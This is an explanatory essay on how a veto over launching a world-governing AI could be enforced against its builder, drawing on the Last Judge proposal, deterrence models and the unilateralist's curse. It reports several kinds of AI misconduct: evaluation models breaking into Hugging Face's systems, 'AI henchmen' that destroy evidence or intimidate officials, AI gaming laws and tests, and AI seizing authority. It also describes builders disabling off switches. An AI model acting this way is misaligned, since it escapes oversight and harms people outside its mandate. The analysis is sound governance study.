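# How a veto on launching a world-governing AI could be enforced against its builder

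## What is being vetoed, and what counts as launch

A launch veto is the right of some person or body to forbid switching on an AI that somebody else has built. It matters most for a world-governing AI, meaning one that acts on goals its builder fixed in advance and that people give lasting authority over the world's affairs, or that is able to take it. Nobody has built such a system. Researchers have argued about how to build one decently since at least 2004, and the idea that a trusted person should be able to veto the launch at the last moment is about as old.

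A current AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. In training, the builder processes enormous amounts of data on specialised chips, and software adjusts the weights until the model does roughly what the builder wants. Running the finished model is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, meaning chips and the processing they supply. The weights are stored as a file, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

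The builder, which may be a company, a state or some other kind of project, holds both the weights and the compute, so it can launch alone. Its staff can start the model on its own machines, as they do every day during testing. A car maker, by contrast, needs drivers before its car can hurt anyone. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, starts from this difference. METR argues that testing before release suits cars and children's toys because the main risk falls on the customer, whereas merely possessing a powerful AI, or using it inside the company, can endanger people who never bought anything. The veto holder, the person or body with the right to forbid the launch, starts with only that right.

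### The Last Judge

The oldest form of the veto appears in a proposal about what goal such an AI should have. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted the AI to work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and to act where those improved wishes agree, rather than have programmers, himself included, write down moral rules for all time. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, illustrates the worry with the ancient Greeks. If they had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, they would have asked it for glorious deaths in combat.

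The programmers might still get the definition wrong and discover the mistake only after the AI was running the world. Yudkowsky therefore considered having them appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the AI's predicted outcome beforehand and return one bit, 1 or 0.

The judge can answer only yes or no because a fuller answer would let the programmers steer. If they can inspect the future their AI intends and send it back with corrections, they will be tempted to correct whatever they dislike, and they will end up dictating its goals. A single bit lets the judge stop the project without giving anyone that control. Yudkowsky wrote that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". He calculated that programmers who may try three candidate answers get about 1.6 bits of control over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three), and he thought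 they should be extremely reluctant to try sixteen, which would give them four bits. The Arbital page adds a practical reason for the same reluctance. If a project needs a dozen attempts, the one that finally passes is probably just the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

Yudkowsky doubted his own proposal for a Last Judge. "But should the past have a veto over the future?" he asked, and imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would have been glad to see slavery gone, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Any future that contains moral progress will contain something that horrifies a judge from the present, so the judge's horror is weak evidence that the AI has gone wrong. He expected the theory of safe AI, once worked out, to determine whether a Last Judge was necessary, and he warned that setting one up safely would not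 be trivial. Later in the same text he relied on the judge more heavily. To a reader who feared that a majority's extrapolated wishes might coerce everybody else, he replied that the Last Judge "has to say 'Yes' first". Under that rule the judge's silence counts as a refusal, which gives the judge more power than a right to object would.

All of this assumes that the builders will obey the Last Judge's one-bit verdict. In Yudkowsky's text, the programmers can halt the AI themselves, vote to dissolve it, or delegate the decision to the judge, so the judge's power comes from the people it is meant to restrain. He calls for many safeguards, but the programmers impose them on themselves to curb their own urge to meddle. If the judge returns a 0 and the programmers decide that the judge is a fool, they still have the weights and the machines, and could launch anyway.

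The later refinements leave this gap open. One Arbital suggestion puts the judge in a room with explosives that go off on a 0, so that the programmers learn nothing beyond the refusal. That closes the channel through which they might tune the AI to please the judge. It does nothing to the AI, which they could run again with the check taken out. Another suggestion moves the judge into the software:

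1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone alive.
2. It separately extrapolates the wishes of the project's contributors, who get a bare up-or-down vote on the first result.
3. After a down vote it recomputes, leaving out those parts of people that would act alone and without concern for others if they had the power, and the contributors vote again.
4. After another down vote it shuts down safely.

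This veto is more careful than one held by a single person in a room, but it is part of code that the builder wrote and can edit. The Arbital page mentions setting up "commitment mechanisms" or "check-and-balance mechanisms" early, to hold later developers to the agreed goal, but offers no design for either.

### How a builder could get around the judge

In *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Thomas Cederborg describes ways such a safeguard can fail. He considers a variant in which the off switch goes to an extrapolated person, a computed version of some human with more knowledge and more time to think. The switch may not trigger because its makers built it badly. Reckless people may remove it, confident that they have found the objectively correct goal. Cederborg points out that the people in charge by then may not be the ones who worked out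 how to give an AI a goal.

In his third scenario, a careful team installs the switch, and the switch keeps stopping the launch. The team concludes, reasonably but wrongly, that the switch is faulty, and it takes each further veto as more evidence of a malfunction. It also fears that a rival is about to launch something far worse, and investigating the switch would give that rival more time. So the team disables the switch and goes ahead, without feeling that it is defying anybody. This is probably the most troubling of the scenarios for anyone designing a veto, since choosing conscientious builders does not prevent it.

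Cederborg treats each of these as sufficient to show that an off switch leaves the choice of goal as urgent as before. His main argument, though, is that a judge that works exactly as designed may approve a terrible goal. Suppose the builders mean to extrapolate a man named Steve, but because they have a false belief about what a human mind is, the procedure extrapolates something in Steve's neurons that is not quite Steve. The resulting mind is clever enough to see exactly what has happened. But because it did not grow out of a human, it feels uneasy about overruling anything that humans began, so it lets the launch through. Steve does not object, because he never understood the flaw (if he had, he would not have joined the project). The AI does not object either, because its goal consists of those same mistaken definitions.

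The story is contrived, and it depends on the judge being a computed mind, so it doesn't apply to the flesh-and-blood judge of 2004. But Cederborg found a real example to support the general claim that a judge can approve a bad goal without noticing. One proposal for combining people's wishes has their representatives bargain, and if the bargaining fails, a random person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people would sincerely like to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, the random draw is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than an empty future. They would concede almost everything to the 1% to avoid the draw. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page agreeing that this was more than enough reason to drop the random draw as the starting point for bargaining, and acknowledging that he might have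 missed the problem himself.

Cederborg does not oppose the off switch. He compares it to a seatbelt, which is useful to a sane driver but dangerous to one who thinks it makes crashes harmless. His argument does imply a limit on enforcement, which can make the builder follow the judge's answer but can't make that answer wise. Enforcement becomes a problem when the judge returns a 0 and the builder wanted a 1.

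### Four moments that could be called launch

A 0 also has to come before launch, the point at which the AI can act on the world under its goals and nobody can reliably stop it any longer. That point could be the end of training, the start of internal use, public release, or an irreversible grant of authority.

When training ends, the complete AI exists, even if it hasn't done anything yet. METR calls training much less reversible than internal use or public release. A company can take a model off the market or tell its employees to stop using it, which ends the danger from that use, but the weights remain, and METR worried that somebody might steal them. The remaining weights are a bigger problem for a veto, because the builder it binds also holds them, and finished weights are hard to contain.

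Internal use comes next and can last months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April. Even then, Anthropic gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to make the model generally available. During internal use, models and the employees who use them often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the models' weights. Delaney and colleagues also expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would help competitors.

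Public release is therefore a poor trigger for a veto. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, points out that a provider can keep a model for its own exclusive use permanently, and that the model could do anything from small errands to, in future, running large parts of the company's operations. A veto triggered by release would never apply to such a model. Attaching the veto to "deployment" doesn't obviously help, because the boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment is blurred, as Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They describe internal use as upstream of release, since the models a company uses privately affect which models it later sells and how soon.

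A model can also affect outsiders without being released. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that one of them was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI later attributed most of the activity, which ran from 11 to 13 July, to an internal-only research model. According to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, OpenAI first detected something suspicious on 19 July.

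That is a particular difficulty for the Last Judge, who needs a predicted outcome to look at. In Yudkowsky's scheme the AI itself computes the prediction, so somebody has to run the model before anybody can veto it. The veto can still come before the first use in which the AI can reach anything outside a sealed test, but the veto holder then needs some reason to believe the test is sealed. Current advice to companies goes part of the way. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly urges OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". In both cases the builder still decides what to do with the results.

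The irreversible grant of authority is the moment Yudkowsky had in mind. He wrote that there must come a time when the last decision is made and the programmers play no further special role. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for something similar in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research group Forethought, which proposes handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs once they are aligned, coherent and well-tested. If such a handover happened openly and on a known date, a veto holder would have an obvious point at which to intervene. But an AI that is able to take authority does not have to wait for a grant, and it could become impossible to stop while it was still officially a research tool.

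A veto must come before whichever of these moments turns out to be irreversible, and for a sufficiently capable system that could be internal use. The prudent deadline is therefore the first internal use outside a sealed test. The means of enforcing the veto should be in place before training ends, because from then on the builder has everything it needs to use the system. With such an early deadline, the veto holder has less evidence because the system has done very little, and a builder who is refused then will find it easy to believe that the veto holder is mistaken.

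## When a veto binds a builder

A veto binds a builder if the builder cannot launch against it, or expects launching to turn out worse for it than obeying. Suppose a company has finished training a world-governing AI, keeps the weights on its own disks, and owns a data centre with enough chips to run them. If the company can still launch after a veto, the veto binds it only if it expects to do worse by launching than by obeying.

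A threat binds a company if the company takes it seriously, even if it is a bluff. A real threat that the company has never heard of does not bind it. The same veto can therefore bind a cautious company but not a reckless one. A company may also obey out of respect for the veto holder, as Yudkowsky needed his programmers to respect the Last Judge, but then the veto stops binding it if that respect is lost.

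### Advisory, deterrent and incapacitating vetoes

An advisory veto is one that the builder may ignore. If the company's managers disagree with the refusal, they can have an engineer start the model with the same command as before. The refusal may still do some good, since it can embarrass the company and give an employee with doubts something to cite, but it won't stop managers who have already decided to launch.

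Under a deterrent veto, the company can still start the model but faces a penalty if it does. Its managers have to guess how likely someone is to stop them, how much that would hurt, and what they would lose by obeying.

An incapacitating veto makes defiance impossible, whatever the managers' motives. If an engineer enters the launch command, the model does not run, because the company lacks something required to run it, such as a cryptographic key that only the veto holder has.

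Unfortunately, this company already has everything it needs, and it is hard to take any of it away. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips) to train, but that a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. If the veto holder cuts the power to the data centre, the company can copy the weights to another machine. Confiscating the disks may not help either, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Running one copy on a few chips may not amount to a launch, though, because an AI meant to govern the world would probably need many copies running at once. The shortage of chips might not stop it if it were good enough at acquiring them itself.

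In practice, a veto incapacitates a company for as long as the company needs to get around it. If breaking a lock takes three months, the veto holder needs some other way to stop the launch after that.

### When defiance pays

The simple calculation below models the deterrent veto with illustrative numbers, none of which anyone has measured. G is the builder's gain from a successful launch, S is its loss if somebody intercepts the launch, and q is the chance of interception. H is the loss the builder expects from a rival if the builder obeys the veto, for instance because the rival launches instead. A world in which nobody launches counts as zero.

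1. A builder that defies the veto succeeds with probability 1 − q and gains G. With probability q it fails and loses S. On average it gets (1 − q)G − qS.
2. A builder that obeys gets −H.
3. Defiance pays when (1 − q)G − qS > −H.
4. Collecting the terms in q gives G + H > q(G + S).
5. Deterrence therefore needs q ≥ (G + H)/(G + S).

| Gain G | Penalty S | Loss from obeying H | Chance of interception needed |
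|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 83% |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 92% |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 100 | 20 | more than 20 | no chance is enough |
| 100 | 400 | 20 | 24% |

This reasoning comes from the economics of crime, particularly Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974). An offender weighs the proceeds against the punishment and the odds of getting caught, so the authorities can make up for a low chance of catching offenders with a harsher punishment. The last row of the table shows an example.

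In the fourth row, even certain interception fails to deter the company, because it would rather be caught than obey if obeying means a loss greater than 20. That is right only if interception also prevents the rival's launch, perhaps because the authorities shut down every project at once. If the rival can still launch, the company that gets caught suffers that loss on top of its punishment. With a punishment of 20 and a loss of 30 from the rival's launch, S is 50, and the required chance of interception is 130/150, or 87%. That would be hard for any monitoring system to achieve, but it's possible.

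The same correction shows why fear of catastrophe is a weak deterrent in a race. Suppose any launch, by anyone, carries an expected loss of 50 for everybody. The company's gain from launching falls from 100 to 50. If it obeys, it loses 50 because the rival launches instead. If it is caught, it loses the same 50 plus the punishment of 20. The required chance of being caught is (50 + 50)/(50 + 70), or 83%, the same as if there were no danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) derives a similar result for two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. When the catastrophe hits both of them whoever causes it, its size cancels out of the decision about who goes first. The result depends on the rival being sure to launch. Tan contrasts it with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which rivals who can still choose whether to start racing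 may hold back if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

The builder's temptation to cheat also depends on how it ranks bad outcomes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that its model of competing states treats defeat by a rival as being as bad as nuclear war or a takeover by misaligned AI. States would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs, so in some cases cheating would be somewhat more tempting than the model suggests, because losing to a rival would be less bad than it assumes.

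### Making obedience cheaper

H may be easier to change than q or S, though most talk of enforcement concerns those two. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development while either might secretly continue. In its worked example, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to a country and mutual restraint is worth 2.5. A country that gets caught ends up with 1.0, because the other restarts its programme and they race. Cheating breaks even when (1 − q) × 3.2 + q × 1.0 = 2.5, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The figure is low because the rival is also holding back, which makes restraint worth almost as much as successful cheating. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the 32% is not a real-world estimate.

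The company with finished weights could get a similar deal. If a share of the proceeds from whatever launch people eventually approve left it 50 better off for obeying, H would be −50. With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 20, the required chance of interception would drop from 83% to 42%. Tan's proposed windfall clause is close to this, with the winner of the race sharing the prize with the loser. In Tan's model, an equal split removes the incentive to go first.

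However, deterrence that relies on low odds of getting caught usually fails against a builder that miscalculates. Gan points out that when the chance of detection is 32%, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. In the last row of the table, a company that ignores the 24% chance of interception succeeds in launching 76% of the time. Such a veto deters builders that calculate correctly, but a 76% failure rate against irrational ones seems far too high when the AI would govern the world.

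Catching such a builder takes much more monitoring than deterring a rational one. In Gan's example, deterrence at the start of the pause takes monitoring that turns up 0.032 findings per month. Gan's formula implies that holding the chance of a successful breakout to 5% would take about 0.25 findings per month, which is nearly eight times as much and four and a half times the most that either country in the example would pay for.

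### Penalties after a successful launch

S covers only what the builder loses if somebody stops it. It leaves out fines, trials and prison after a successful launch because the builder may by then control the courts, the police and the treasury. Even if the AI has escaped the builder's control, the people who would have imposed the penalty may be unable to. Tan makes the same point about liability for an existential disaster, which is useless if nobody is left to collect.

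Tan proposes that the builder post a large sum with an independent custodian before deployment. The builder would forfeit it by deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. In the illustration, a deposit of 50 lowers the required q from (G + H)/(G + S) to (G + H − 50)/(G + S). With a penalty of 20 and H at 10, the required q falls from 92% to 50%. But a company that governs the world could take the deposit back, or might no longer care about money. Tan accepts that a leading company may rationally forfeit the deposit to avoid losing the race and, with it, its independence. Fully correcting the incentive would require a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, which Tan says nobody could post.

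Penalties after launch could still deter the builder, because the AI might turn out to be much less capable than its builder thought, leaving courts able to punish the builder even if nobody intercepted the launch. Suppose the builder puts the chance of this at one half and expects a penalty of 20 if it happens. An uninterrupted launch is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 to it on average, and with S at 20 and H at 0, the required chance of interception falls from 83% to 67%. The more a builder doubts its own AI, the more later penalties deter it, but a builder about to override a veto probably has few doubts.

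A partial launch, by contrast, can benefit the builder even if somebody stops the AI, because it may already have won the builder customers, money or allies. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on false reporting in supply chains, gives the algebra for a cheat who keeps the proceeds after getting caught. If detection takes the proceeds away, a penalty of 20 deters cheating for a gain of 100 when the chance of detection is 83%. If the cheat keeps them, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection, which here is 120. The builder can therefore gain from a launch that is stopped late, even if the same penalty would have been sufficient had it been stopped a week earlier.

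The other case is an AI that obeys the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes roles should refuse to break the law even when the person they work for orders them to. If the company's AI were like that, the courts might still be able to hold the company to the law after launch, because the AI would not help it evade them. And if the veto had the force of law, the AI might refuse to take part in the launch.

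If the veto holder could rely on this, it would be a good reason to put the penalties back into the calculation. But the company trains the AI, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that loyal AI agents do not follow the law by default. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that break the law whenever doing so serves their principal on balance. Such agents might destroy evidence, bribe or intimidate officials, and move assets out of creditors' reach. A company planning to defy a veto would want henchmen, and it could also use them before launch to lower the chance that anyone notices.

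An honest attempt to make the AI obey the law might also fail. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that an AI might learn to follow the wording of legal rules while violating their purpose. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that sanctions will surely fail to restrain a capable AI that treats the law as an obstacle to work around. It is an open question whether researchers can build an AI that regards itself as bound by the law, and tests for this are hard to trust because AI agents tend to game what people measure. Both papers also expect AI systems to help make law, and an AI that writes the law it obeys offers the veto holder little protection. So it makes sense to give no weight to penalties after launch unless someone independent of the builder has established before launch that the AI would uphold them, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

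### The builder who wants to save the world

Some builders may not care about punishment. Suppose the head of the company believes that the AI will end war and disease, and would happily go to prison for it. S is then zero, and the condition becomes q ≥ (G + H)/G. If the head fears no rival, only certain interception deters. If the head fears a rival and being caught would stop the rival too, the required q is above 1, so no chance of interception deters. If being caught would leave the rival free, interception must again be certain. In all three cases, the builder has to be made unable to launch.

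Tan gives a reason to expect builders of this type in an AI race. A builder that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's has an extra motive to launch first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium equals D(π_self − π_rival), where D is the loss from ruin and the π terms are the builder's estimates of the chance that its own AI, or its rival's, turns out safe. If a builder puts these chances at 90% and 70% and D is 1,000, its premium is 200. Doubling D doubles the premium. Warnings about AI's dangers can therefore make a self-confident builder more eager to defy a veto, because it hears them as warnings about its rival.

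Fines and prison are also irrelevant to the careful team in *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI*, which disables an off switch that it believes is broken. That team cares about its project, which gives the veto holder some leverage. If a refusal comes with reasons and a real prospect of approval later, the team can keep its project alive by obeying, and could lose it for good if caught disobeying. It also helps if the builder can see that its rivals are under the same veto. This leverage is probably a stronger deterrent than any fine, but it fails if the builder believes that a rival is only weeks from launching.

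### Acting in time, and being willing to act

The chance of interception, treated so far as a given number, depends on whether the veto holder can detect the forbidden launch, decide what to do and act in less time than the builder needs to complete it. Gan states the equivalent condition for two countries, which is that one side must be able to discover a secret advance and restart its own programme in less time than the other side needs to catch up.

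That window can shrink without any visible change. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret programme would run faster on them. If detection takes ten months, it is fast enough on the first day of the agreement, but a year later the follower would overtake the leader before being detected.

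For a company with finished weights, the window is much shorter because it has already done the slow part. Gan assumes that inspectors make findings at random at a steady rate, so the chance of at least one finding depends on the rate times the length of the window. Monitoring that has a 32% chance of exposing a secret programme within 12 months has about a 0.1% chance of exposing one within a day. To have a 32% chance of exposing a launch that takes a day, monitors would have to be good enough to uncover a violation every two and a half days on average. Even the builder may be slow to notice, as OpenAI was when its own models got into Hugging Face.

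Deciding how to respond also takes time. If the model takes two days to start up and reach the outside world, and a committee takes three days to convene, the committee will meet too late even if monitoring is perfect. The veto holder can avoid this delay by agreeing in advance on the response to a violation. It can also slow the launch with locks that take the builder weeks to break, or watch for earlier signs, such as the training run itself.

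The other condition is credibility: the veto holder must be willing to act once it has detected the launch. In Gan's example, a country that catches its rival cheating can keep waiting or restart its own programme, which costs money and raises the risk of catastrophe. Restarting is worth 1.0 to the country and waiting 0.6, so its threat to restart is believable. If the payoffs were reversed, the country would do nothing, its rival would know that, and the monitoring would be pointless.

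A veto holder faces an equivalent choice. Shutting down the company's data centre might interrupt services that millions of people use, and the veto holder might be wrong about the danger. If the company thinks there is a 95% chance that somebody will notice the launch but only a 50% chance that the veto holder will then act, q is about 48%, which is too low for any row in the table except the last. Raising the penalty may not help, because a judge or a minister may be less willing to impose a penalty of 400 than one of 20, in which case q falls as S rises.

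Deterrence requires states to believe that violations will have consequences. Barnett acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to extreme measures such as military force, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to follow through. That seems plausible for governments that have made sacrifices to accept a pause. The argument is less reassuring when the veto holder has given up nothing and faces a popular company that can credibly claim its AI would cure diseases.

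### What to ask of any means of enforcement

Promises, custody of chips, controls inside chips, laws and force can all be tested against the same case, a company that has the finished weights and its own data centre.

1. Does it take effect before launch? For a sufficiently capable system that means before the first internal use outside a sealed test. A penalty that arrives later counts only if the launch fails or the AI will uphold the law against its builder.
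2. Does it reach a system that the company keeps for its own use and never releases?
3. Does it need the builder's cooperation, and if so, when? A builder may agree to inspections or locks years in advance, when it expects to benefit from the trust they bring. That agreement is useful if the builder cannot withdraw it after hearing no.
4. Who controls it? If the builder does, the veto is advisory, whatever the paperwork calls it. If an outsider does, that outsider must be willing to use it, and could also use it to block a good launch or to protect a launch of its own.

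## The unilateralist's curse when any one holder can launch

A veto might bind one company perfectly and still fail to prevent a launch, because another company may have an AI of its own. Suppose five builders have each finished a world-governing AI. All five want what is best for everybody and would abandon the project if they thought it harmful. Together they are still far more likely to launch a harmful AI than one such builder alone, because only one of them has to misjudge the harm.

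*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own fallible judgement. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have released rabbits there but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

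### The arithmetic of one mistake among many

The model has N agents considering an initiative, here the launch. The launch's true value, V*, is positive if it would serve the common good and negative if it would do harm. No agent knows V*. Each one sees V* plus a random error and launches if the total is above zero. The errors are independent and average zero, so no agent is biased towards launching.

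If a launch has a true value of −1, and errors in judging that value follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, a typical misjudgement is about as large as the harm.

1. A builder launches wrongly if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time.
2. It holds back the other 84% of the time.
3. All five builders hold back with probability 0.84⁵, or 42%.
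4. At least one of the five therefore launches 58% of the time.

| Builders able to launch | Chance of a wrongful launch | Estimate each must demand to bring the chance back to 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.1 |

The risk from five builders falls to that of a single builder only if each of the five waits for an estimate of about 0.8, instead of launching on any estimate above zero. Under this stricter rule, at least one of the five would still launch more than 98% of the time if the launch were truly worth +1, because only one of them has to be convinced.

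Bostrom and colleagues calculate a different threshold, the one with the best average result when a launch is as likely to be good as bad. They assume that true values also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two agents, each should then launch only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. Members of even a small group should therefore be much more cautious than an agent acting alone.

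Real builders' errors are probably not independent, because they hire from the same universities and may use the same safety tests. If all five relied on one flawed test, they would all make the same mistake, and the risk would fall back towards 16%. But a company that has spent billions on an AI probably overrates it. If each of the five overestimated the value by 1 on average, and their errors were independent, each would launch half the time and at least one would launch 97% of the time. A veto holder would face this optimism as well as the curse, though *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper that preceded the published article, treats them as separate problems, since optimism could lead even a lone agent to act.

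The number of agents, N, is also larger than the number of companies, because it includes any thief with a copy of the weights and any manager who can start the model without asking colleagues.

### What the principle of conformity asks of a builder

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who care about the common good and know that any one of them could act alone should become less willing to do so. Their willingness should fall just enough to eliminate the excess launches if everyone followed the principle. The paper suggests three ways of doing this, which would require quite different things of a builder who thinks a veto is mistaken.

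Under collective deliberation, the agents share their evidence and reasoning in the hope of agreeing. The builder would have to show the veto holder its test results and listen to the reasons for the refusal. If the five builders averaged their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of a wrongful launch would fall from 58% to about 1%. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing, and that sharing the information can be dangerous. If a builder explained to its rivals how its AI works, more of them could become able to launch one. If the talks end in disagreement, deliberation alone gives the builder no reason to obey the veto.

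Under the meta-rationality model, the builder should revise its own estimate of the launch's value. The reasoning comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth, so sensible bidders bid less than their own estimate. Likewise, a builder about to launch alone should consider how accurate its estimate is likely to be, given that it is the most optimistic in the group.

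*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, works through a version of the curse in which each agent gets a good or bad signal. Suppose five builders each run a test that is right three times out of four, and the launch was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand. One builder's test result is good. If the others would all launch on a good result, this builder's decision matters only when all four got bad results. Four bad results and one good one leave a 4% chance that the launch is good, so the builder should hold back.

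However, if every builder reasons this way, none of them launches on a good result, and the others can't infer anything about their tests from the fact that they haven't launched. Each builder is then back to relying on its own test. The post's solution is for agents to act on a good signal only some of the time. Fifteen agents with 75% accurate signals would each act on a good one about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, they would wrongly launch a harmful AI 43% of the time, compared with 99% if each followed its own signal and 2% if they took a majority vote. The objection that the curse applies only to irrational agents is therefore partly right, but rational agents who can't talk to each other still do badly.

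A builder facing a veto has an advantage over those silent agents because it knows someone disagrees. It should lower its estimate of the value of launching, and by more if the veto holder judged the same evidence independently. The careful team in Cederborg's scenario did the opposite, treating each refusal as further evidence that the switch was broken.

Moral deference requires the least change in the builder's beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues summarize it as "comply in action, defy in thought". The builder can still believe, and say publicly, that the veto is a mistake, as long as it doesn't launch. They note that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person able to act decide, would work if everyone followed it. They suggest deferring to existing laws and customs that prevent lone action, holding a majority vote among those able to act, or, if no vote is possible, acting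 only if you think a majority would approve. With five builders and a true value of −1, a majority vote cuts the chance of a wrongful launch to 3%.

This kind of restraint has a precedent. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

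Deciding who gets to vote is harder. As Bostrom and colleagues note, a vote restricted to those able to act may leave out people who could have acquired the ability but thought the idea was bad. This would probably be a serious bias among builders of a world-governing AI, since people who think nobody should build one would not be among them. The 2013 paper gives the example of mafia bosses whose cartel survives because none of them will break ranks. Five builders could similarly satisfy the principle by voting to launch while everyone else on Earth objected. A veto holder from outside the group avoids this problem.

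The veto holder doesn't have to be especially wise, either. The 2013 paper draws a parallel with the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is normally justified if people do better by following it than by following their own judgement. If one person, exactly as fallible as each builder, decides for all five, the chance of a wrongful launch is 16% instead of 58%.

All of this depends on the builders complying. If four builders launch only if their estimate is at least 0.8, but the fifth launches on any estimate above zero, the chance of a wrongful launch is 27%. Enforcement is needed only for builders that reject moral deference, since those that accept it will obey the veto anyway.

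### Three objections

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters in most situations. Many cities could afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the stratosphere, yet it seems very unlikely that one would do so against the wishes of the rest of the world. Countries settle such questions through long negotiations in which they share their estimates. Similarly, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of development exist to find dangerous ones.

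Armstrong thinks the curse does matter where there is a small chance of extreme harm, regulation is weak, and the technology is new, and he names future AI as a case of all three. Nobody could catch a mistaken launch at a later stage, either.

His remarks on extreme risks suggest why the curse could be severe for AI. With little data on rare disasters, people have to rely on theoretical models, so their conclusions vary widely. If the typical error in the example is twice as large as the harm, a single builder launches wrongly 31% of the time, and at least one of five does so 84% of the time. If the harm is three times as large as the typical error, at least one of five launches wrongly less than 1% of the time. The curse is therefore stronger when sensible people disagree about whether there is any danger than when the danger is obvious, and advanced AI is much closer to the first case.

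A different objection is that defiance has mostly done good. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, also on LessWrong, cites Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. The post argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of prison, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further.

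Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that it's unclear whether the principle would have done more good than harm historically, because mavericks started much of what people now recognise as progress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. The 2013 paper also discussed Galileo, who on a strict reading of the principle should have obeyed the Catholic Church, and described this as embarrassing for the argument.

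They offer several replies. People may remember successful defiance better than failures. The relevant voters may include outsiders, such as the many members of the public who would have backed Ellsberg. Past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. The 2013 paper adds that humanity may have been lucky, because its pursuit of science was in effect one enormous gamble that happened to turn out well.

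The reply about deference seems the strongest. It makes the objection depend on whether today's AI builders are too timid, which is hard to argue. The post accepts that caution makes sense for things like weapons technology, but says that the harms there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. AI companies are different, because their founders disagree about the harms and several say they are building the technology for everyone's benefit. Petrov's example also counts against the objection, since he used his independence to prevent a launch.

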